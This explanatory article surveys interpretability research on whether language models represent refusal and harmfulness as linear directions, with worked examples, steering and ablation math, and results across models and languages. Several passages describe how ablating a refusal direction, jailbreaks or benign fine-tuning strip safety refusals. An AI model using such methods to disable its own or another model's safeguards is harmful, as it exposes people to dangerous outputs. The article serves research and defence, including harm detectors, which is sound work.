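# Are refusal and harm represented linearly in language models?

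## What does it mean for a model to represent refusal or harm linearly?

Chat models are large language models trained to converse with users. They answer most requests but refuse some, such as a request for help with a fraud or a weapon. To find out how a model arrives at a refusal, researchers record the numbers it computes while processing a request and look for patterns that separate the requests it refuses from those it answers. Some have reported that the decision to refuse corresponds to one direction in the space of those numbers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made this claim in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Other researchers have reported a second direction for the model's assessment that a request is harmful.

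If these claims hold, a weighted sum of the model's activations is enough to detect a harmful request, and adding one fixed list of numbers to those activations is enough to cause a refusal. But "linear" covers at least four different claims, and evidence for one does not automatically support the others.

### From a request to an activation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most models. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to what is already there:

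$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The vector $x_i^{(l)}$ is the activation of token $i$ at layer $l$. The residual stream is the running sum that each layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

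Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so an activation in the middle of a request contains no information about how the request ends. Researchers therefore usually look at activations just after the request. A chat model receives each request inside a chat template, which puts fixed tokens before the instruction to open the user's turn and fixed tokens after it to close that turn and open the assistant's. The tokens after the instruction, called post-instruction tokens, are identical for every request, so any difference between two activations at the same one must come from the text before it. The model predicts the first token of its reply from the last of these tokens. Arditi and colleagues searched all the post-instruction positions for a refusal direction. The position researchers choose differs between models. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026)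 uses the last token of the prompt in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and the fifth from the end in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

Language models learn to refuse largely through safety fine-tuning. A model trained only to predict text does not refuse consistently, so developers train it further on conversations in which the assistant refuses harmful requests, or on pairs of replies with the better one marked. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used both methods to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around refusals. The average harmfulness score of its answers to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

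Pan and colleagues also note that a model may already recognise toxic content before any safety training, so we can look for a harmfulness direction as well as a refusal direction. A refusal direction makes a model refuse when added and comply when removed. A harmfulness direction tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful, regardless of how it responds. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that the two directions differ.

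### Directions, with a worked example

Imagine a model whose activations have only three numbers. Over a set of harmful requests the average activation is $(7,8,1)$, and over a set of harmless ones it is $(4,4,1)$. The difference-in-means is

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} = (3,4,0).$$

Its length is $\sqrt{9+16}=5$. Dividing by the length gives the unit direction $\hat r = r/\lVert r\rVert = (0.6,0.8,0)$.

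Now a new request arrives with activation $h=(6,9,2)$. Its projection, meaning how far it lies along the direction, is

$$\hat r^\top h = 0.6\cdot 6 + 0.8\cdot 9 + 0\cdot 2 = 10.8.$$

The harmful average projects to 10.6 and the harmless average to 5.6, so by this measure the new request looks harmful.

Cosine similarity compares two vectors by angle alone, $\cos(a,b) = a^\top b / (\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert)$. It runs from $-1$ for opposite vectors through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for vectors that point the same way. Since $(6,9,2)$ has length 11, its cosine with $\hat r$ is $10.8/11$, or about 0.98. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) gives cosines of $-0.18$ in a Llama model and $-0.28$ in a Qwen model between the refusal direction and a direction for a compliant persona, and treats the two directions as approximately perpendicular. These cosines are much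 closer to 0 than to $-1$, but two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0, so the refusal and persona directions do overlap somewhat.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs, $h' = h + \alpha\hat r$. With $\alpha=5$, the harmless average $(4,4,1)$ becomes $(7,8,1)$, exactly the harmful average. Ablation sets the component along the direction to zero:

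$$h' = h - (\hat r^\top h)\,\hat r = (6,9,2) - 10.8\,(0.6,0.8,0) = (-0.48,\ 0.36,\ 2).$$

Ablation makes the new projection 0. A typical harmless request in this example projects to 5.6, so ablation has pushed the activation well past the harmless average. An affine correction avoids this by setting the projection to the harmless average instead. Arditi and colleagues add the vector at a single layer but ablate the direction at every layer, and they apply both operations at every token.

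A linear probe is a classifier that compares a weighted sum with a threshold, labelling a request harmful if $w^\top h + b > 0$. Setting $w=\hat r$ and $b=-8.1$, which puts the threshold halfway between the two averages, gives the new request a score of 2.7. Researchers usually fit $w$ to labelled examples instead, and the result may differ from the difference-in-means. For example, the weights $(1,0,0)$ with $b=-5.5$ also put the two averages on opposite sides of the threshold, but their cosine with $\hat r$ is only 0.6. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which studies refusals for lack of knowledge rather than for safety, reports that the difference-in-means in Qwen3-1.7B differed from the direction found by a trained probe. The difference-in-means also reflected topics and dates that happened to differ between the two sets of questions.

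Yao, Li and Liu (2026) go further in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, arguing that a steering vector and a probe's weights are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Suppose someone makes the second number in the example ten times larger everywhere and adjusts the later layers to compensate. The model's answers stay the same, but the difference-in-means becomes $(3,40,0)$, while a probe needs the weights $(0.6,0.08,0)$ to give the same scores as before. The cosine between them drops from 1 to 0.21. The result of comparing probe weights with a steering vector therefore depends on a choice of scale, which studies seldom state.

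The choice of prompts matters as much as the formula. Arditi and colleagues contrast harmful with harmless instructions, whereas *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* contrasts refused with non-refused ones. On ordinary data the two contrasts are nearly the same, because safety-trained models refuse most harmful requests and few harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues concede that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or might not match any concept with a simple name.

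### The linear representation hypothesis

All these methods are based on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. A model can encode more concepts than it has dimensions if the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature that a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak version, in which some features are. Known counterexamples refute the strong version, but the weak version is nearly impossible to refute because any nonlinear feature can be treated as an exception.

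Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, tried to pin down what the hypothesis states. They worked at the very end of the model, where it has a vector $\lambda(x)$ for the text so far and a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each possible next word, with

$$P(y\mid x)\propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y)\big).$$

A concept, for them, is anything that can vary on its own, such as male versus female. They found three readings of "linear" in the literature:

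- As a subspace: the differences $\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})$ and $\gamma(\text{woman})-\gamma(\text{man})$, and all similar pairs, point along one shared direction $\bar\gamma_W$.
- As measurement: a linear probe on $\lambda(x)$ gives the probability of the concept.
- As intervention: adding some vector $\bar\lambda_W$ to $\lambda(x)$ makes "queen" more likely relative to "king", and leaves concepts that vary independently, such as French versus English, where they were.

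The first reading implies the second. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are $\lambda^\top(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king}))$, and by assumption that difference is a positive multiple of $\bar\gamma_W$, so the shared direction is itself a probe. The steering vector is generally different, because it must be perpendicular to the probe directions of all the independent concepts. With additional assumptions, Park and colleagues prove that the probe and the steering vector coincide under a particular way of measuring angles, which they call the causal inner product. In practice they estimate it as $\langle a,b\rangle = a^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} b$, where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the word vectors, and the steering vector is then $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$.

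"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, word pairs lined up with a shared direction much more closely than random pairs did. Adding the male-to-female vector to the model's representation of "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word, and adding more of it pushed "king" out of the top five.

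It is unclear how much of this applies to refusal. No two words differ only in refusal the way "king" and "queen" differ in gender. The theorems also cover only the last layer, while researchers usually take refusal directions from earlier ones. Lee and colleagues describe this mismatch as a general one, since experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. One study in their survey tested refusal and five other concepts in a 28-layer model and found that probing and steering worked best at layer 15.

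A claim that a model represents refusal or harm linearly should name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. It should also say whether it is about information that the activations contain or information that the model uses. The choice of feature can decide the result. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes reached 62 to 75% accuracy at telling whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% on the same kind of activations when the labels were the current player's piece or the opponent's. Likewise, a probe may do well on the label "harmful" and badly on "refused", or the reverse.

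### Concepts that need more than one dimension

Some concepts do not fit on a line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues define a feature as a function that maps each relevant input to a point in a space of one or more dimensions. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the coordinates splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that are statistically independent, $p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$, as latitude and longitude might be. A feature is also reducible if such a split shows it to be a mixture of cases that never occur together, in one of which $b$ stays at zero, such as a list of dog breeds with one coordinate per breed. A feature is irreducibly multi-dimensional if no rotation and shift achieves either.

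Days of the week are their main example. Several models represent day number $\alpha$ as a point on a circle, at $(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7})$. If Monday is day 0, it sits at $(1,0)$, Tuesday at $(0.62,0.78)$ and Sunday at $(0.62,-0.78)$. Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so that coordinate alone can't distinguish them. Moving forward one day takes a rotation, and no fixed steering vector can do this for every day. The step from Monday to Tuesday is $(-0.38,0.78)$, while the step from Thursday to Friday is $(0,-0.87)$, in nearly the opposite direction.

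Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circle. Of 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Next, the researchers moved an activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. The older GPT-2 also has the circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly. The researchers found few other interpretable features of this kind, and they say they don't know whether this is due to the models or to the search method.

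A weekday circle is still linear in the sense that it lies in a flat plane and two weighted sums recover it. Harm would be represented nonlinearly if, for example, harmful requests lay on a ring of radius 5 and harmless ones at its centre. The two averages would coincide, so the difference-in-means would be zero, and no single weighted sum could separate the groups, although distance from the centre would separate them perfectly. Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, writes the general form of steering as $h \leftarrow f^{-1}(f(h)+\alpha e_1)$, which transforms the activation with an invertible map $f$, changes one coordinate, and transforms it back. Ordinary steering is the special case in which $f$ is linear.

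### Four claims that can come apart

When researchers call refusal or harm linear, they may mean any of the following:

1. The concept is linearly readable: one weighted sum of an activation, with a threshold, separates the cases.
2. It is linearly controllable: adding or removing a fixed direction changes the model's behaviour in the expected way.
3. It is one-dimensional: a single direction accounts for all of it.
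4. Its direction is constant across layers, token positions and kinds of conversation.

Suppose the later layers of the three-number model decide on refusal from the second number alone. The first number still averages 7 for harmful requests and 4 for harmless ones, so a probe on it can work well even though changing it has no effect on the answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a milder form of this with a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features, and removed different groups of features. Removing features that mattered to the probe but not much to the model's output changed the model's true-or-false answer in 6% of cases. Removing equally large groups that mattered to both changed it in 13 to 27%, and removing random groups changed it in 1%.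 *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) compared a probe's confidence with the effect of steering on individual medical questions and found no relation (a correlation of $-0.002$).

A direction can also control refusal even if a probe can't read refusal from it. Suppose the third number, which averages 1 for both kinds of request, is always 1. A probe can then learn nothing from it. But if the later layers produce a refusal whenever that number is very large, adding 10 to it will make the model refuse harmless requests, even though the model never uses it that way in normal operation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that a vector that reliably shifts behaviour towards refusal can be used to control the model, but more evidence is needed to show that the model itself computes refusal through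 it.

Failed steering is also weak evidence. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) draws no causal conclusion in either direction, because a preliminary check that should have changed the model's answers changed none out of 400.

A model can represent a concept fully linearly and still use several directions for it. Suppose requests about weapons raise the model's activation along one direction, requests about fraud raise it along another, and the model refuses when either is high. A probe can read each direction, and steering along either produces refusals. But ablating the first leaves refusals about fraud in place, so removing refusal entirely requires ablating both. Pan and colleagues report a similar pattern in Llama, where the changes made by safety fine-tuning were approximately linear and confined to few dimensions, but several orthogonal directions predicted refusal.

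The fourth claim can fail even when the first three hold in every setting. Suppose the harmful and harmless averages differ by $(3,4,0)$ in one kind of conversation, as before, and by $(3,-4,0)$ in another. Along the direction from the first kind, the difference in the second is $0.6\cdot 3 - 0.8\cdot 4 = -1.4$, so harmful requests there score lower than harmless ones on average. The first number alone would still separate the harmful and harmless averages in both kinds, provided that the two harmless averages agree on it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a similar case for truth. A probe fitted on conversations with an ally failed on conversations with a rival, whom the model never answered truthfully, but a linear probe fitted on both kinds recovered the truth perfectly. Small amounts of steering along the second probe's direction had no clear effect on the answers, so the study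 shows that truth can be read from this direction but doesn't establish whether the direction can control the answers.

The same problem arises across layers. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) compares three forms of the same requests and finds that their activations are separable from layer 1 onwards. However, a direction fitted at each layer predicted refusal well only at much later layers. Its AUC, the chance that a refused prompt scores higher than an answered one, first passed 0.95 at layer 31 and exceeded 0.99 at layers 50 to 55. Many studies nevertheless fit a direction at one layer and apply it at others. This is mathematically possible because the vectors have the same number of coordinates at every layer, but as Yao and colleagues point out, it assumes that the coordinates mean the same thing at both layers.

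## What is the evidence for a single refusal direction?

The evidence for a single refusal direction comes from experiments that change a model's activations and then count its refusals. Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3. These experiments directly test whether refusal can be controlled linearly, but it is less clear what they imply about how many dimensions refusal involves.

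### Choosing the direction

Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions for training, and 32 of each for validation. The harmful ones came from public test sets such as AdvBench, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. They computed one candidate vector, the difference-in-means, for each combination of layer and post-instruction token. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens, so it has 160 candidates.

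To rank the candidates, the researchers needed a quick measure of refusal. A model's refusals tend to open with the same few tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". If $R$ is the set of these tokens and $p_t$ is the probability that the reply begins with token $t$, the measure is

$$\text{refusal metric} = \log\sum_{t\in R}p_t-\log\sum_{t\notin R}p_t .$$

It is 0 when the refusal tokens have half the probability, about 2.2 when they have 90%, and about $-2.2$ when they have 10%.

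The selected vector was the candidate whose ablation gave the lowest average metric on the harmful validation prompts, among those that met three conditions. Adding the vector had to raise the average metric on harmless prompts above 0. Ablating it had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, with a KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) below 0.1. The vector also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because one from the very end might only block the word "I".

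In Llama 3 8B, the selected vector came from layer 12 of 32, at the fifth token from the end. In Qwen 72B, it came from layer 62 of 80, at the last token.

### Removing it and adding it

The ablation test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, which covers ten categories such as fraud, malware and disinformation. Arditi and colleagues scored the replies in two ways. The refusal score is the share of replies that contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, labels as safe. In Llama 3 8B, ablation lowered the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15.

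They also ran the opposite test, adding the same vector without rescaling it while the models processed 100 harmless Alpaca instructions. The models then refused requests that they would normally answer. For example, when asked to list five books on machine learning, Gemma 7B responded that this "would be unethical and potentially harmful".

The two scores exist because phrase matching alone can't tell whether a reply without a stock refusal phrase is harmful, or even coherent. For Llama 3 8B, only one reply in 100 contained a refusal phrase, but Llama Guard classified 15 as safe, so at least 14 replies neither refused in the usual words nor gave harmful content. The first-token metric has similar faults. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) point out in *COSMIC* that it would count a reply beginning "I can do that!" as a refusal, but not one beginning "Here's why I cannot help". The fall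 in both scores for Llama 3 8B is far too large for such errors to explain, but they could easily produce a difference of a few points between two directions.

### Why one switch does not imply one dimension

Together, the tests show that a single direction is enough to switch refusal off and on for prompts of this kind. As the three-number model from earlier illustrates, this does not imply that the language model stores refusal as one number and uses that number to determine whether to refuse.

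Its harmful average was $(7,8,1)$, its harmless average was $(4,4,1)$, and the unit direction between them was $(0.6,0.8,0)$. Suppose its later layers produce a refusal if the first number is above 5.5 and the second is above 6, and an answer otherwise. Ablating the direction turns the harmful average into $(0.64,-0.48,1)$, which fails both conditions, so the model answers. Adding the difference turns the harmless average into $(7,8,1)$, which meets both, so the model refuses. The direction therefore passes both tests, but the projection onto it is not enough to predict what this model does. A request at $(12,4,1)$ has a projection of 10.4, almost the same as the harmful average's 10.6, but the model answers it because its second number is too low.

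The tests can't detect such a structure because they move activations a long way along a line that crosses both thresholds. To find the second quantity, a researcher would have to vary activations in other directions, or find prompts for which only one quantity crosses its threshold. Blunt harmful requests and everyday tasks probably include few such prompts. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an "existence proof" that such a direction exists, and say that their extraction method relies on heuristics and is probably not the best one. The title of their paper makes a stronger claim, since "mediated by a single direction" suggests that nothing else determines whether the model refuses.

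### What the selection step adds

The researchers chose the best of 160 vectors by testing them all, so the result shows that at least one difference between harmful and harmless activations controls refusal, at a particular layer and token. It doesn't show that the difference controls refusal wherever it is measured. The 100 test requests were separate from the validation prompts, so the result isn't due to luck on a small sample. But the selection rule favours vectors that produce the behaviour the tests measure, and its KL condition discards candidates that disturb harmless prompts. A small disturbance is therefore expected from the selection and isn't a separate finding about refusal. The condition also covers only the first token of the reply, so it doesn't establish how ablation affects the model's other abilities.

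A rule based on refusal tokens might select directions that only block refusal words. *COSMIC* tests this by ranking directions without using the output text. For each candidate, Siu and colleagues added the vector on harmless prompts and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting average activation and the normal average for harmful prompts. They also ablated it on harmful prompts and compared the result with the normal harmless average. They made these comparisons only in the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless activations differ most, and chose the candidate with the highest sum of the two similarities. Across eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the directions chosen this way generally worked about as well as those chosen by refusal tokens. The finding therefore doesn't depend on a list of words, although the candidates are still differences in means and the interventions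 are the same.

In the same experiments, the effect varied by model. Ablating the *COSMIC* direction led Qwen2.5-7B to comply with about 90% of harmful test requests, but Gemma-2-9B with fewer than half. On Gemma-2-27B, the original selection rule did not converge, and ordinary ablation of the *COSMIC* direction produced no harmful answers. Siu and colleagues also report that the largest Llama and Qwen models were easy to steer into complying but harder to steer into refusing harmless requests. If refusal depended only on a single stored number, that number should be about as easy to raise as to lower, so this asymmetry is some evidence against the simplest version of the single-direction claim.

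Another experiment in *COSMIC* suggests that the difference-in-means can capture different things in different models. Siu and colleagues used a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, to make models refuse everything, then computed the usual difference between harmful and harmless requests. Since the models now refused both, that difference should reflect harm much more than refusal. When they ablated the resulting vector in normal conversations, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 84% of harmful requests, compared with 63% for a vector from normal training runs. Qwen2.5-72B complied with only 17%, compared with 89% for a normal vector.

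### Does the direction carry over to other languages?

If the direction represents refusal in general, rather than features of English text, it should also work in other languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated the English prompts into 13 more languages and repeated the tests on models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. They call a language safety-aligned if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. Yoruba was the clear exception. With its activations unmodified, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of 572 harmful requests in English, 3.5% in German and 82.9% in Yoruba.

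Ablating the English direction raised compliance in every language and every model. In three models, ablating the German, Chinese or Thai direction brought compliance close to or above 90% in the other safety-aligned languages. Adding a direction reduced compliance to nearly zero in most languages. But in Yoruba, adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B only lowered compliance from 58% to 28%.

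Wang and colleagues explain the transfer by showing that the difference-in-means vectors of different languages are almost parallel. They attribute the lower refusal rates outside English to weaker separation between harmful and harmless prompts. They measure separation with the silhouette score, which is high when points lie close to their own group and far from the other. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score is 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. Weaker separation can't be the whole explanation, because the score is higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, yet the model complies with far more harmful requests in Yoruba.

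With only one language in which the models rarely refuse, the 2025 results could not settle whether Yoruba was a special case. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested Qwen2.5-14B. It complied with 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. When compliance starts that high, a direction can seem to work when it does nothing, so Ivanova computed the share of the remaining gap that ablation closes:

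$$\Delta=\frac{c_{\text{after}}-c_{\text{before}}}{1-c_{\text{before}}}.$$

Ablating the English direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 87.9% to 97.7%, so $\Delta$ is about 0.81. Ablating the Bashkir direction instead lowered compliance there to 72.2%, so $\Delta$ is $-1.30$. Ablating the Tajik direction had no effect in Tajik. In English, compliance was 93% after ablating the Belarusian direction, 33% after ablating the Tajik one and 6% after ablating the Bashkir one.

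The transfer is therefore mostly one-way. The English direction controls refusal even in languages where the model seldom refuses, but directions extracted from those languages are not usable. Ivanova concludes that they are too weak or noisy to control refusal in any language. This limitation comes from the extraction method as much as from the model, since a model that hardly ever refuses in Bashkir provides few examples of refusal from which to extract a direction. The study covers one model, and Ivanova checked the machine translations through related languages and was least confident in the Bashkir ones.

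*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) is a benchmark of 385 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in 18 languages. The prompts in each pair have the same structure and length, so neither feature can be used to tell them apart. Earlier work using optimisation had found evidence that whole families of directions control refusal in English. Starting from this evidence, Ifebi and colleagues fitted five perpendicular directions to activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the multilingual Aya-Expanse-8B, and measured the margin between harmful and harmless prompts along each. Along the first direction, the margin in Qwen was 9.7 in English and averaged 5.3 in the other languages, while in Llama the figures were 2.8 and 0.75. Along the other four, the margins outside English were near zero or negative in all three models, and the researchers call refusal across languages "effectively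 one-dimensional".

This agrees with the near-parallel vectors that Wang and colleagues found, but it is weaker evidence about dimension than it seems. The search began from a difference-in-means vector, which already contains the entire gap between the two averages. In the three-number model, the direction $(0.8,-0.6,0)$ is perpendicular to the difference, so both averages project to 0.8 along it and the margin is zero, but the model could still use that direction to decide whether to refuse. Margins also measure only how well refusal can be read from activations, so they don't show whether steering along the other four directions would change refusals in, say, Korean.

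*Minionese* also found limited transfer to the languages with the least training data, such as Zulu and Guaraní, where the margin was close to zero even along the first direction in all three models. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the refusal mechanism remains intact but harmful requests in these languages fail to trigger it. The English direction's success in Bashkir and Tajik fits this account.

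### Refusal before safety training

Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, tested whether safety fine-tuning creates refusal from scratch, in which case a single refusal direction might be a by-product of the training method. They gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, which had not gone through chat training. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Both kinds of model refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't simply refusing at random.

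Refusal directions taken from the chat versions of Qwen and Gemma also control refusal in the base versions. Adding the direction to the base models raised their refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%, and ablating it removed nearly all refusals. In these two models, chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism already present in the base models.

An obvious alternative explanation is that the base models were trained on a lot of chatbot output. Both came out after ChatGPT, and readers of the post pointed out that the developers of Qwen2, the next version of Qwen, had included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models in its initial training. LLaMA 1 is more informative because its training data predate ChatGPT. It also refused about half of the harmful requests, and adding a direction made it refuse more. But Kissane and colleagues call many of its refusals incompetent,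 because the model answered that it didn't understand or didn't know how. A phrase-matching score can count these along with refusals on moral grounds. Ablation did not stop LLaMA 1 from refusing, which Kissane and colleagues take as a hint that no single direction mediates refusal in this model. In Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA 1, ablation worked with Vicuna's own direction but not with the base model's. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeats the instruction, so its age may not explain the difference. In a later check, Pythia 12B, whose training data are public, refused 13% of harmful requests.

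Arditi and colleagues had also compared base and chat models, but without intervening. They found that the base model's activations align with the chat model's refusal direction much more on harmful requests than on harmless ones, as the chat model's own activations do. They infer that safety training repurposes an existing representation for refusal. If so, the direction may have begun as a representation of harm that chat training later connected to refusal.

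## Are judging a request harmful and refusing it the same thing inside the model?

The models refused most of the harmful prompts that Arditi and colleagues used to find their refusal direction. So if a model represents harm and refusal separately, this difference-in-means direction mixes the two.

The three-number model can illustrate this. Suppose its first number tracks harm, averaging 7 for harmful requests and 4 for harmless ones, and its second tracks refusal, averaging 8 before a refusal and 4 before an answer. The usual comparison is between the first and last rows of this table, whose difference is the familiar $(3,4,0)$:

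| Request | Average activation | Projection onto $(0.6,0.8,0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | $(7,8,1)$ | 10.6 |
| Harmful, answered | $(7,4,1)$ | 7.4 |
| Harmless, refused | $(4,8,1)$ | 8.8 |
| Harmless, answered | $(4,4,1)$ | 5.6 |

With the same threshold of 8.1, a probe along this direction mislabels both middle rows, classifying the refused harmless requests as harmful and the answered harmful ones as harmless. The middle rows also let us separate the two concepts. Subtracting the second row from the first leaves $(0,4,0)$, which is refusal alone, and subtracting the fourth from the second leaves $(3,0,0)$, which is harm alone.

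### Requests on which harm and refusal disagree

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected such mismatched requests for *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They studied chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families, and used plain requests rather than jailbreaks. They had found that the models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the prompt lacks the post-instruction tokens. This suggests that refusal at least sometimes forms at those tokens, even though the last token of the instruction already has access to the whole request. So they recorded activations at both the last token of the instruction and the last token of the entire prompt.

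Zhao and colleagues computed the average activation for refused harmful requests and for answered harmless ones, both at the last instruction token and at the end of the prompt. They then checked which average the mismatched requests were closer to, meaning harmful requests the model answered and harmless ones it refused. At the last instruction token, the answered harmful requests were closer to the harmful average, and the refused harmless requests were closer to the harmless average. At the end of the prompt this was reversed, and requests grouped by whether the model refused them. Zhao and colleagues also tried the other post-instruction tokens and the last few tokens before them, but only the last instruction token sorted both kinds of mismatched request by harm in all the models.

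The researchers raise another possible explanation for the result at the end of the prompt. Activations there might still represent harm, but the model might have misjudged the mismatched requests. If the model mistook a harmful request for a harmless one, its activations would be grouped with those for harmless requests, and it would answer. Grouping can't rule this out, because the people who wrote the dataset chose which requests to label "harmful", and the model may classify them differently.

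### Asking the model for its judgement

Zhao and colleagues used steering to decide between the two readings. Their harmfulness direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the last instruction token, and their refusal direction comes from the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1. But adding either direction makes the models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals doesn't distinguish them.

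The researchers therefore appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm and telling the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Normally a model that detects harm replies with negative words. Here it has to reply with an affirmative one, so a direction that represents harm and a direction that produces refusals should have opposite effects. The researchers' conference slides illustrate the results with two requests:

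| Request | Without steering | Steering along harmfulness | Adding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Making a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

The cake result for the refusal direction is weak evidence by itself, because a direction with no effect would also leave the answer at "No". The bomb result is much more informative. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it to a harmful request should make "Certainly" more likely, yet the answer changes to "No". The simplest explanation is that the direction promotes negative replies whatever the question.

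When the researchers presented their work on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected to that explanation because answering "No" to a question isn't refusing, since a model that refuses would decline to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name, and that the direction seems to encode the output of refusal words. They agreed that it is unclear whether models have a more general concept of declining. They expected steering to produce a mixture of real refusals and replies similar to "No" if the question didn't prescribe the two answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the refusal direction is not a harm judgement than of what the direction represents.

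Reblitz-Richardson (2026) later repeated the test in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, with mixed results. Steering along a harm direction flipped 33% of judgements in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But in a stricter version, which used vectors of equal length and compared them with random directions, the harm direction flipped none of Llama's judgements and pushed them slightly towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson rests the causal claim on the Qwen model alone.

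### Detecting harm when the model doesn't refuse

If a model represents harm and refusal separately, a detector based on the harm signal should work even when a jailbreak has suppressed refusal. Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether its activation is closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. Latent Guard in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of harmful requests reworded to be persuasive, compared with 17.8% for the classifier Llama Guard 3 8B. The two were roughly comparable across the other kinds of jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues also found that jailbreaks moved activations at the end of the prompt towards those of requests the model answered, while the harm signal stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak.

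Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that the harm signal barely changed. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests for the same effect on a much larger scale, using ordinary training data such as everyday instructions and maths problems. The researchers fitted linear probes to eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, then applied the same probes, unchanged, to 138 fine-tuned versions. Compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of these versions, and one model complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

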